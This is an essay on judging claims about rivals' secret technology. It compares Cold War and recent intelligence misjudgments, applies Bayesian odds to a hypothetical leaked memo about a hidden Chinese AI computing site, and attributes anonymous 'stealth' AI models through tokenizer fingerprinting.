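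## Comparing the claim with past alarms and past misses

Historians can now check many older claims about rivals' secret technology against archives, inspections and testimony from people who worked on the programmes. In the first four cases below, people overestimated a rival, and in the last four they underestimated one.

| Case | Evidence at the time | What was really there | How long correction took | Main error |
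|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1939–45 | German scientists had discovered fission and started work early | A modest reactor project | About five years | Assuming Germany would make the same choice as America |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Missile tests, Sputnik and Soviet boasts | Four launchers in 1961, against a forecast of up to 500 | Nearly four years | Assuming Moscow would mass-produce the missile it was testing |
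| Soviet cybernetics, 1961–66 | Party documents and enthusiastic books | Few computers and no national network | About two years in the White House, longer in the CIA | Mistaking ambition for achievement |
| Soviet beam weapon, 1977 | Satellite pictures of an odd building, steel spheres and hydrogen | A test site for nuclear rocket engines | 15 years | Fitting every clue to one theory |
| First Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | Reports of delays and few inside sources | A bomb almost four years before the "most probable" date | About three weeks after the test | Watching the wrong production method and underrating Soviet science |
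| Biopreparat, 1970s–1989 | An anthrax outbreak with an innocent official explanation | A vast biological weapons programme | About 15 years | Trusting a civilian cover |
| Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 | Clean inspections of declared sites | Secret work on enriching uranium | About ten years | Looking at declared sites and modern methods |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Models and papers that DeepSeek had already published | A model that rivalled the best American ones | Days | Paying too little attention to public work |

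### The German atomic bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter of warning to President Roosevelt. The fear was reasonable. According to HistoryNet, Americans knew that Germany had begun uranium research two years before the United States and had quickly rebuilt a damaged Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use.

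In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about German work and was assuming that German officials, knowing the same physics, would make the same decision. At about that time they were deciding that a bomb could not be built in time to affect the war.

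British intelligence, which had a spy in German scientific publishing, concluded by the end of 1943 that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, would not rely on this because the evidence was indirect and largely consisted of what the British had failed to find. The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and soldiers who followed the Allied armies into Europe, found better evidence. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, studied papers from a laboratory in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to build one soon. Groves was not convinced until the following spring.

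In Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable*, Joshua Rovner criticises Groves for repeatedly playing down signs that Germany had no serious programme. He still finds the caution understandable, because a false alarm would have done little harm by then, while missing a Nazi bomb could have been catastrophic. Another contributor, Timothy McDonnell, observes that the Americans kept working at the same pace after learning that Germany had no serious programme, with the Soviet Union as their new reason.

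### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November the Gaither committee, a group of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon threaten America's bombers on the ground. Its secret report leaked to The Washington Post in December. By 1960 the American press was crediting the Soviets with hundreds of launchers, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an intelligence veteran's recollections. John Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" that year.

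The agencies' own forecasts were also far too high. The table combines figures from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* and Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history released in 2011.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | – | – |
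| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | – | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The analysts did notice some evidence against a rapid build-up. In November 1958 a panel of engineers and officers expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by the following July. By August 1959 there had been only 15, so the panel dropped the idea of a crash programme. But the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and the analysts took this to mean that Moscow would build it in large numbers. Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few. The SS-6 was bulky and its extremely cold fuel could not stay in the missile for long, so they preferred to wait for a smaller successor.

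The lack of physical traces should have counted for more. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch areas and could confirm only one, the known test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that the forecast force would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. American spy planes had not covered the whole country, but it was hard to believe they had missed an effort of that size. The Air Force still believed they had, and argued that the agencies were failing to collect the evidence. The dispute became so bitter that the August 1960 estimate carried 36 dissenting footnotes.

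The agencies corrected the error once they had better sources. An American satellite returned its first usable pictures of the Soviet Union in August 1960. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to look stronger than he was. His word alone was not enough, but better satellite pictures that summer supported it. In September the agencies estimated in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers able to hit the United States. The Air Force still dissented, estimating about 50.

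The September analysts also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual figure was 91. Once they could see what Moscow already had, they could forecast the next two years fairly well. They still saw a Soviet threat, and estimated that Moscow had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of which could hit targets in Europe. An alarm about one weapon can be badly wrong even if the rival is strong in another.

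### Soviet cybernetics

The closest precedent for claims about secret AI is an alarm over computers. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, in 1948. Stalin's press attacked it as a pseudo-science, but after his death Soviet scientists embraced it and used the word for almost anything involving computers, including AI. Some of them proposed linking regional computer centres into a national network that would help plan the entire economy. In October 1961 the Communist Party included cybernetics in its new programme, and the Soviet press began calling computers "machines of communism".

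*The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009), by the historian Slava Gerovitch, describes how this alarmed Washington. The CIA set up a special branch to study the subject. Its head, John Ford, was briefing Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the defence secretary's house on 15 October 1962 when news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to the president, warned that the Soviets might have factories run by self-teaching computers by 1970. If America continued to neglect cybernetics, he wrote, "we are finished". According to an earlier article by Gerovitch (2008), Schlesinger had based his memo on CIA reports, so he was not an independent source.

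President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to have experts investigate. Kenneth Arrow, an economist on Wiesner's panel, judged that Soviet mathematical planning went no further than what American companies were already doing. He also pointed out that nobody had worked out how to make good use of the data the Soviets were collecting. Herbert Simon, an AI researcher who took part in the panel's work, recalled that its members had called the CIA's report a fairy story. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see for himself, and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

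The CIA kept issuing alarming reports. In 1964 its analysts described plans for a computer centre in Moscow that would manage the economy. The institute responsible worked in a few crowded rooms and had no computer until 1967, when it received its first and installed it in a local high school. In 1966 the analysts counted 350 computer centres that might become part of a national network, although most had only one machine and did not share it. The CIA's 1966 report still described Soviet cybernetics as evolving under the direct supervision of a council at the Academy of Sciences.

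Another declassified CIA report, on Soviet AI research, was more careful. It described AI as a field that researchers had barely begun to explore, and stated only that AI would strengthen the Soviet system if it greatly improved decisions about the economy or national strategy.

Gerovitch thinks the CIA mistook Soviet scientists' enthusiasm for government policy. The scientists were sincere, and the Party did endorse cybernetics, but officials whose power depended on the old way of planning blocked the reforms. The defence ministry was building its own network and refused to share it, because it already had all the money it wanted and feared losing some if it cooperated. A CIA analyst who had asked how many computers the planners had, and which officials would let them use more, would have been much less worried.

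It is easy to make the same mistake with China's AI policy documents and treat official ambition as evidence of capability. But the comparison is limited, because Chinese companies have released models that anyone can test, whereas the Soviet planners had little to show beyond their plans. The cybernetics case is a good reason to distrust arguments from official ambition, but not to dismiss capabilities that outsiders have measured.

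### The beam weapon at Semipalatinsk

On 2 May 1977 Aviation Week (1977) reported that the Soviet Union was developing a device to destroy missile warheads with a beam of charged particles. Its editorial claimed that the Soviets had made a technical breakthrough that might soon neutralise America's entire missile force. Major General George Keegan, who had retired in January as head of Air Force intelligence, had been pressing the case inside the government since 1975.

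Keegan's evidence came from a site near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Central Asia. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) compares Keegan's interpretation of each clue with what visitors learned there in September 1992. Keegan's supporters thought a huge building with concrete walls three metres thick housed a particle accelerator, but it contained test reactors for nuclear rocket engines. They also thought steel spheres 18 metres across would store energy from nuclear explosions, but the spheres were tanks for liquid hydrogen, the rockets' propellant. The flames that satellites had detected came from engine tests.

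American analysts first guessed that rings of sensors around the site tracked drifting gas, but some later decided the layout was too precise for that and the sensors must be for aiming a beam. The sensors measured radiation from the tests, so the first guess was close.

President Carter, his defence secretary and the CIA all rejected the claim within weeks. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, objected that Keegan's case rested on a series of worst-case assumptions that all had to be right. But Pike finds no sign that anyone proposed nuclear rockets instead. The United States had ended its own nuclear rocket programme and could see no obvious mission for a Soviet one. The Soviets also scheduled tests when no American satellite was overhead. The officials were right to doubt the beam weapon even though they had no better explanation of the site.

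Keegan was not completely wrong, as the Soviets may also have used reactors there to test ideas for lasers. Pike believes the alarm increased political support for American spending on beam weapons, which grew from 1978, though the dates alone do not prove it. The story also reached young Russian scientists, who reportedly looked forward to working on "Keegan's beam" at Semipalatinsk and were disappointed to find that it did not exist.

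### The first Soviet atomic bomb

In July 1948 the American *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. American analysts had learned that the Soviet leadership was seriously worried about slow progress in 1947. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* reports that Groves predicted the Soviets would need 20 years and that President Truman thought they would never match the American achievement.

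The Soviets tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American analysts had repeated their forecast of 1953 five days earlier, according to a CIA account of the failure. The National Security Archive found that some of them repeated it again about three weeks after the test, because they had little contact with the people doing scientific intelligence. An American aircraft had already collected radioactive dust from the explosion by then, and Truman announced the test three days after that last forecast.

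One reason for the error was technical. A reactor that makes plutonium for a bomb can use either heavy water or very pure graphite. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that the CIA knew the Soviets could make heavy water on a large scale, but did not know they had chosen graphite. Analysts with accurate information about one method can still miss a programme that uses another. Many Americans also thought Soviet science was backward, as Jackson and colleagues point out, and that an authoritarian system would struggle with such a project. They did not know how much Soviet spies had learned from the American project.

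The analysts soon made the opposite mistake. In August 1950 the CIA estimated that the Soviets had 25 atomic bombs available, but Garthoff says they had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

### Biopreparat and Iraq

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which the government set up in the mid-1970s with drug and vaccine production as its cover. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory and said so publicly the next year. Moscow blamed infected meat, and some respected Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

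The officials were right. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a programme far larger than Western agencies had imagined. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and in 1994 a team that included some of the former doubters published evidence that the spores had come from the military site. The programme had stayed secret because weapons scientists use much the same equipment as vaccine makers, and because the treaty did not provide for inspections.

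Soviet leaders had also misjudged a rival. They expanded their biological weapons programme partly because they believed the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, but President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

Iraq also hid a nuclear programme while it was under inspection. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began working secretly on enriching uranium. International inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared and reported nothing wrong. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers and information from a defector found equipment that used giant magnets to separate uranium. The Americans had used this method during the Second World War and abandoned it as wasteful. Western analysts had not expected anyone to revive it, but it suited Iraq, which could build much of the equipment itself instead of buying parts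 that foreign agencies were watching for.

The discovery embarrassed the agencies and made them more willing to believe the worst. In 2002 they concluded that Iraq had restarted its weapons programmes, partly on the word of Curveball, an informant who had made up his claims.

### DeepSeek's R1

Senator Mark Warner told the Hindustan Times that the agencies were "caught off guard" when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. He called their work on China's progress a "crappy job". President Trump called the release a wake-up call.

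But DeepSeek had hidden very little about the model's abilities. It released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024, and in December it published V3, the base model for R1, with a long technical report. Anyone who tested these models would have known that the company was close to the frontier. The agencies and investors had missed a public programme, so the R1 episode is weak evidence that China is hiding better ones. It is stronger evidence that the agencies could overlook a secret programme.

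The reaction again went too far for some, as with the unsupported claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 banned chips.

### Why the same errors recur

Many of these mistakes came from assuming that a rival thinks as we do. Compton expected Germany to race for a bomb because America was about to. American analysts did not look for the magnets Iraq was using, because no American engineer would have chosen them. The assumption can lead to overestimates if the rival decides against something we would do, and to underestimates if the rival chooses a method we would reject. For the smelter memo, an analyst might ask what the company would gain from one huge secret site, given that other Chinese laboratories release good models from ordinary data centres.

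Money and status visibly affected the missile estimates. The Air Force, which had most of the American bombers and missiles, gave the highest estimates of the Soviet force, and a large Soviet force was an argument for buying more of both. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest. Parkinson and Potter conclude that the dissenting footnotes served the short-term interests of each service. Yet the Army and Navy were nearly right, so showing that someone has an interest does not show that he is wrong. Experts also do not always follow their interests. Simon joked that his panel had been too honest, because endorsing the cybernetics scare would have brought American AI research all the money it could use.

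Underestimating a rival can also serve someone's interests. Nancy Gallagher, another contributor to the roundtable by Jackson and colleagues, suggests that Groves and others kept up the belief that Soviet progress was slow because it helped them argue for competing with Moscow instead of cooperating. Analysts who expect a long American lead in AI may likewise have a policy to defend.

Officials also expect more blame for missing a threat than for exaggerating one. Garthoff recalls that intelligence officers considered worst-case estimates prudent because an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate seemed only to give the country more protection than it needed. He objects that this treats the rival's plans as fixed. If America builds more missiles in response to an imaginary gap, the Soviets may build more in reply, bringing their forces closer to the false estimate.

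The political scientist Alex Bollfrass studied Western estimates of foreign nuclear programmes and reported in Good Authority in 2018 that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. If fear of blame were the main cause of error, overestimates should have been more common. His later study, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, compares American, British and West German estimates of India and Argentina during the Cold War. He concludes that the agencies did not habitually exaggerate, except when they expected an arms race. That exception matters for AI, which officials in Washington routinely describe as a race with China.

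The Indian case also shows how analysts overreact to their last mistake. In 1969 British intelligence said it would be able to give six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale underground test. India exploded a device underground in May 1974 without any such warning. Afterwards the agencies portrayed India as more eager for a nuclear arsenal than it was. American agencies had overcorrected in the same way after the Soviet test of 1949, and did so again over Iraq after 1991. Readers should therefore be wary of claims about Chinese AI that became popular soon after DeepSeek's surprise, when people had just been embarrassed by underestimating China.

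Finally, people who already believed in a hidden programme tended to explain away the lack of evidence for it. The Air Force attributed the missing launch sites to poor intelligence, and Groves doubted British reports that there was little to find. Such explanations are sometimes right, as they would have been for Biopreparat. But they become less plausible as the supposed programme gets bigger, because hiding 500,000 construction workers is far harder than hiding a laboratory in a vaccine institute.

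### Why no reliable base rate follows

The share of overestimates in the table (four of eight) can't be used to estimate the chance that the smelter story is true, because the cases were chosen to be instructive and a different selection would have given a different share. The underestimates also aren't alarms that proved right. In 1949, for example, hardly anybody was saying that the Soviets were about to test a bomb. A proper base rate would require a list of all the claims made about hidden programmes and the number that proved right, and nobody has compiled one.

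Famous cases are a poor substitute for the full record because people write books about mistakes that had serious consequences. Garthoff lists many little-remembered errors from the 1950s, when American agencies underestimated Soviet medium bombers and uranium supplies and overestimated Soviet submarines and aircraft carriers. These errors did not become public scandals because they had little influence on policy. Correct warnings also tend to attract less attention. Bollfrass makes a similar point about the agencies as a whole, whose failures lead to inquiries while their routine successes go unnoticed.

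He tried to avoid this problem by grading estimates from the archives, including the unremarkable ones. The American and British agencies were right well over 90% of the time, while those of continental Europe were wrong about half the time. But the first figure doesn't mean an American alarm has a 90% chance of being true, because most countries never try to build nuclear weapons. If 95 out of 100 countries had no programme, an analyst who always said "no programme" would be right 95% of the time and miss every real one.

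Other researchers have reached different totals. Bollfrass acknowledges earlier studies that found American agencies tended to overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons, and *Misunderestimation* (2006) describes an uneven record with errors in both directions. Totals can differ because some researchers count forecasts that a country will seek a bomb, while others count estimates of how far it has got. A single forecast is also hard to grade. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) gives the example of a general who puts his chance of victory at 70% and then loses. He may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a large number of such forecasts could show which was more likely.

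Choosing comparable cases is another problem. The smelter story could be grouped with claims about secret weapons, leaks from junior officials, or boasts by companies that want money. The share of claims that proved true probably differs between these groups. Nuclear programmes are the best documented, but they depend on rare materials and special plants, and inspectors have spent decades learning what to look for. A hidden AI model resembles Biopreparat more than a missile base, because it can be built with ordinary commercial equipment.

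The record also leaves out every secret that nobody has discovered, and a false alarm may stay unresolved for years because it is hard to prove that something does not exist. Suppose researchers collected 40 old claims and found that 10 were true, 20 were false and 10 were still open. Depending on the open cases, between 25% and 50% of the claims could be true. That range would still exclude hidden programmes that no one had alleged.

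Historians know most about the secrets of states that lost a war or collapsed. Allied troops searched German laboratories, inspectors entered Iraq after its defeat, and visitors reached Semipalatinsk after the Soviet Union broke up. Investigators have no comparable access to China or to American AI companies. Claims about hidden AI programmes are also recent. If a state had started such a programme in 2024 and kept it secret for as long as the Soviets hid the scale of Biopreparat, outsiders would not learn about it until about 2039.

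## Turning the evidence into a probability

Nobody has compiled a reliable base rate for claims about hidden programmes, so a reader has to start with a rough guess and adjust it for the evidence. Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability from the eighteenth century, gives the size of the adjustment. It is simplest to apply with odds. A claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is:

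new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a* / (*a* + *b*).

### The smelter memo in numbers

The figures in this example are illustrative. The claim to judge is that some company in the province is secretly running about 100,000 H100-equivalents. It leaves out the headline's "China" and "AGI", as well as what the model can do.

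Suppose the reader gave this claim a 2% chance before the memo appeared, which makes the prior odds 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. If the site existed, the chance of such a memo reaching a newspaper would be perhaps 3%, since most secrets of this kind don't leak in any given year. If there were no such site, the chance would be perhaps 0.5%, because somebody could still have forged the memo, misunderstood a smaller project or exaggerated to win a grant. The memo is six times as likely if the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is 6 and the new odds are 6 to 49. The probability is 6 ÷ 55, or about 11%.

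Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 situations like this one, 200 would involve a real hidden site, and a memo would leak in 6 of them. The other 9,800 would have no site, but a memo would turn up in 49 of them. A newspaper would see 55 memos, and 6 would be true.

Most memos like this come from cases without a hidden site, because those cases are far more common than cases with one. People often miss this because they make only the second estimate. They see that such a memo would appear in just one in 200 cases without a site, and wrongly conclude that the claim is 99.5% certain. The chance of a false memo can also change. If easier forgery and keener newspapers raised it from 0.5% to 2%, the ratio would fall to 1.5 and the probability to about 3%.

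Now suppose analysts check satellite pictures and electricity records for the whole province, using methods that would find 80% of such sites, and find nothing. The chance of this result is 20% if the site exists and 100% if it doesn't, assuming the methods never raise a false alarm. The ratio is 0.2, so the odds fall from 6:49 to 1.2:49, a probability of about 2.4%, which is only slightly higher than before the leak.

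A believer may fairly argue that the 80% detection rate should be lower because the company disguised its cooling equipment. If the search would have found only half of such sites, the probability would fall to about 6%. Even a useless search would leave it at 11%, so a failure to find anything can never make the claim more likely. The US Air Force in effect ignored this limit when it kept its high missile forecasts despite the missing launch sites.

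A positive result would have changed the probability more. Suppose the analysts had found a warm factory with new chillers, and the chance of finding one without a hidden AI site was 10%, because other industries use similar equipment. The ratio would be 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or 8, and the probability would rise from 11% to about 49%. Electricity bills would still be useful evidence.

### Counting one leak three times

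Two other newspapers repeat the story the next day. They have seen only the first newspaper's article and would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so each of their articles has a ratio of 1, and the probability before the search stays at 11%. A reader who instead gives all three articles a ratio of 6 multiplies by 6 three times, for a total of 216. The odds become 216 to 49, a probability of about 82% before the search, and the failed search would lower it only to 47%.

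Most sources are harder to classify. The former American official, for example, may or may not have a source of his own. The ratio for his remark should measure what it adds for someone who has already read the memo. If he has a separate source, the ratio might be 3, which would raise the probability from 11% to 27%. If he probably doesn't, it might be 1.2, which would raise the probability to 13%. A reader who can't find out should use a ratio close to 1.2, because officials are often willing to say that an alarming story sounds right.

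The memo is much weaker evidence for the company's boast about its model than for the site's existence. If there is an 11% chance that the site exists, and a 5% chance that a model trained there would beat every foreign one, the chance that both are true is about 0.5%.

### How much depends on the prior

The choice of 2% was arbitrary. The table shows what the same evidence does to other starting points.

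| Prior | After the leak | After the leak and the failed search | If the leak counts three times, before the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 52% |
| 2% | 11% | 2.4% | 82% |
| 10% | 40% | 12% | 96% |
| 30% | 72% | 34% | 99% |

Two people can agree completely about the memo and the search and still reach probabilities of 0.6% and 34%, because they disagree about how common hidden sites are. Arguing about the letterhead won't resolve that disagreement. They would do better to discuss how many companies could afford $1.8 billion of servers, or how easily anyone could withhold about 5% of China's AI chips from companies that want them.

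Every figure in the last column is above 50%. Counting the same report repeatedly can persuade almost anyone, even someone who first gave the claim a 1 in 200 chance.

It helps to write down the prior before reading the details of a story, because a vivid story makes people feel they had always suspected it. A range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure. A reader who puts the prior between 0.5% and 10% can put the claim's probability between 0.6% and 12% after the search, which is a wide range but still far below the certainty of the headline.

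### Hunter Alpha

Stealth models, which companies launch without at first claiming them, are a useful test of this sort of reasoning. As with hidden programmes, outsiders have to work from traces, but the maker usually identifies itself within weeks, so people find out whether they were right. Stealth models have also become common. Hindustan Times reported in August 2026 that ByteDance, Sea and Alibaba had all launched such models that year.

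On 11 March 2026 a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers send questions to many companies' models. Many developers suspected that it was V4, DeepSeek's expected next model. Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters, in *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*, that its profile page listed a trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text it could take in at once) of a million tokens. Both figures matched rumours about V4. Its replies described it as Chinese and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. Daniel Dewhurst, an engineer who had analysed the model, thought its style of reasoning was the strongest clue because style is hard to disguise.

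Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests of AI models, disagreed. He thought Hunter Alpha was probably not V4, because it handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's existing models and seemed to have a different architecture.

He was right. On 18 March the electronics and car company Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its MiMo-V2-Pro. The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* adds that Luo Fuli, the head of Xiaomi's team, had helped build R1 as a researcher at DeepSeek. DeepSeek released the real V4 in April and said it was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

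Most of the evidence for DeepSeek fitted other companies nearly as well. Any ambitious Chinese laboratory might have been testing a large model with a long context window that spring. Laboratories that collect their training text at about the same time will have similar cut-off dates, and a model's statements about its own training are unreliable anyway. Even the style of reasoning, which looked like stronger evidence, could easily have come from a rival team led by someone from DeepSeek. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights and methods, so anyone could learn from them.

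Two of the clues were also not fully independent, because people compared both the size and the context window with the same set of rumours about V4. If those rumours were wrong, neither match was useful evidence.

Some invented numbers show how the mistake builds up. Suppose a developer started by giving DeepSeek a 30% chance, then assigned ratios of 2 to the size and context window together, 2 to the cut-off date and 3 to the reasoning style. Multiplying the odds of 3 to 7 by 12 gives 36 to 7, or 84%. Now suppose the way Hunter Alpha handled tokens was 20 times as likely if the model came from someone else. The probability falls to about 20%. One test on which the candidates differ can outweigh several on which they look alike. The probability doesn't fall to zero, because DeepSeek might have changed its design for the new model.

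Baptista's article quotes two people, Dewhurst and Ozkul, on who might have made the model, and neither mentions Xiaomi, which did make it. A developer who had divided all the probability between the famous laboratories would have given Xiaomi none, and no arithmetic could have fixed that. It is safer to keep some probability for "somebody else", especially when a dozen companies could have made such a model.

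### How a tokenizer can identify a model's family

Ozkul's evidence came partly from the tokenizer, the part of a model that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer may keep a common word whole and break a rare one into several pieces. Laboratories tend to keep the same tokenizer for years because changing it normally means training a new model. They also charge by the token, so they usually report how many tokens each message used.

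*Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) used these reports to investigate an earlier stealth model. A tester can send "Hello", note the token count, then send "Hello elephant" and subtract the first count from the second. The difference shows how many pieces the tokenizer splits "elephant" into, even if the platform has added hidden instructions to both messages. *Identifying Pony Alpha* did this with 17 texts and compared the results with four published tokenizers. The table gives six of the 17 texts.

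| Test text | Pony Alpha | GLM-4 (Zhipu) | Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, world!" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "indivisibility" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A Chinese sentence about language models | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| A number with 15 digits | 9 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Control markers used by GLM models | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Three animal emoji | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |

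Zhipu's GLM-4 matched on 16 of the 17 texts, and the other tokenizers matched on 10 or 11. These totals understate GLM-4's lead, because six of the texts gave the same count for all four tokenizers and so had a likelihood ratio of 1. The long number and the control markers provided most of the evidence, because only GLM-4 matched on either.

The emoji fitted none of the candidates. The blog's author suggested that Zhipu had updated its tokenizer, and took this as a sign that Pony Alpha was a new model. That was a reasonable guess, but someone who had expected a match on all 17 should count a miss as slight evidence against Zhipu. The other results were strong enough to outweigh it. Five days after Pony Alpha appeared, Zhipu confirmed that it belonged to the GLM-5 system.

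The method identifies a model family rather than a particular model, because a company may use one tokenizer for several generations. The guess that Pony Alpha was GLM-5 came from reports that Zhipu planned to release GLM-5 that month.

### Ox Alpha

The same technique produced opposite answers in August. A free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter and OpenCode, a coding tool, on 20 August. A developer known as unclecode had built a program that sends nine test messages to an anonymous model and compares its responses with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six of the nine, including all four tests of the tokenizer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026). No other laboratory's best model matched on more than two of the four tokenizer tests. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had released GLM-5.3 six days before Ox Alpha appeared.

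Other testers thought they recognised cl100k_base, a tokenizer made by OpenAI, which seemed an odd choice for a Chinese company. tbreak, a technology site, reported that the researcher Robert Lukoszko had matched the tokenizer to Microsoft's models and ruled out the leading Chinese laboratories. The maker was still anonymous on OpenRouter, and for a few days many people thought Microsoft's unreleased MAI 2 was the better guess.

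Z.ai then announced that Ox Alpha was its GLM-5.3-Flash. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported this on 27 August, a week after the model appeared.

The confusion most likely arose because the tokenizers are related. Zhipu's researchers wrote in 2024 that they had built GLM-4's tokenizer by adding Chinese and multilingual tokens to cl100k_base, and Microsoft used a version of cl100k_base for Phi-4. The two tokenizers would therefore split English text in much the same way. Chinese text should have been a better test, because only Zhipu had added many Chinese tokens.

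A likelihood ratio compares two explanations, so a clue can strongly favour one explanation over a second but barely favour it over a third. The English counts might raise the odds of Z.ai over DeepSeek tenfold but hardly change the odds of Z.ai over Microsoft. If a reader already thought Z.ai was five times as likely as Microsoft, because Z.ai had tested Pony Alpha in this way, a clue that fitted both equally well would leave the odds at 5 to 1. Lukoszko mistakenly treated a match with Microsoft as evidence against a company whose tokenizer shared the same ancestor.

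unclecode was careful about his result. He wrote that matching fingerprints "prove shared infrastructure, not identity", because a laboratory can run two different models on the same system. His program also compared Ox Alpha only with models it knew, so it could not have recognised an unreleased Microsoft model with unfamiliar habits.

The name was a poor clue to the model's maker. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, an item in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the use of "Alpha" codenames as one sign that the model was Zhipu's. But Xiaomi had used one in March, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4.1 as Quasar Alpha in 2025. The newsletter also considered DeepSeek a candidate because V4 had supposedly debuted as Hunter Alpha, but Xiaomi had claimed Hunter Alpha five months earlier. Anyone who relied on that old mistake would have set the prior probability for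 DeepSeek too high.

The advertised capacity misled testers in a different way. OpenCode advertised 100 trillion tokens a day, which tbreak thought few laboratories could supply, so Z.ai's reported chip shortage seemed to count against it. Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips* reported the company's later statement that it had run Ox Alpha on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and that people had used 62 trillion tokens in the week, about 9% of the advertised capacity. The chip figure is still the company's own.

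Early claims about Ox Alpha's ability were also too strong. Ben Davis, a developer, tested it on ten software tasks, and it scored above 80%, against 65% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He warned that the sample was small. On ten tasks, luck alone commonly shifts a score of 80% by about 13 percentage points, nearly the whole gap. When he ran the full set, Ox Alpha scored about the same as a medium setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had beaten easily on the ten tasks.

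Euronews' *Mysterious, ultra-powerful AI system emerges as China closes in on the West* (2026) appeared two days before TechNode's report and turned out to be right about the country. But a correct guess does not prove that the evidence for it was good. On that date a careful reader might have estimated a 75% probability that the maker was Chinese, which would have been sensible even if Microsoft had then claimed the model.

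### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The stealth models show how important it is to compare several explanations. Intelligence agencies teach a method for this called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and crosses out any evidence that fits them all. The analyst then looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour, and checks how much that result depends on one or two doubtful items.

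Here is the method applied to the smelter, assuming that the memo resembles the office's genuine papers.

| Evidence | Hidden site as described | Small commercial site, exaggerated | Plan that nobody carried out | Forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The memo resembles genuine papers | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits less well |
| A man says he worked for the firm that installed the cooling | Fits | Fits | Conflicts | Fits only if he is lying or mistaken |
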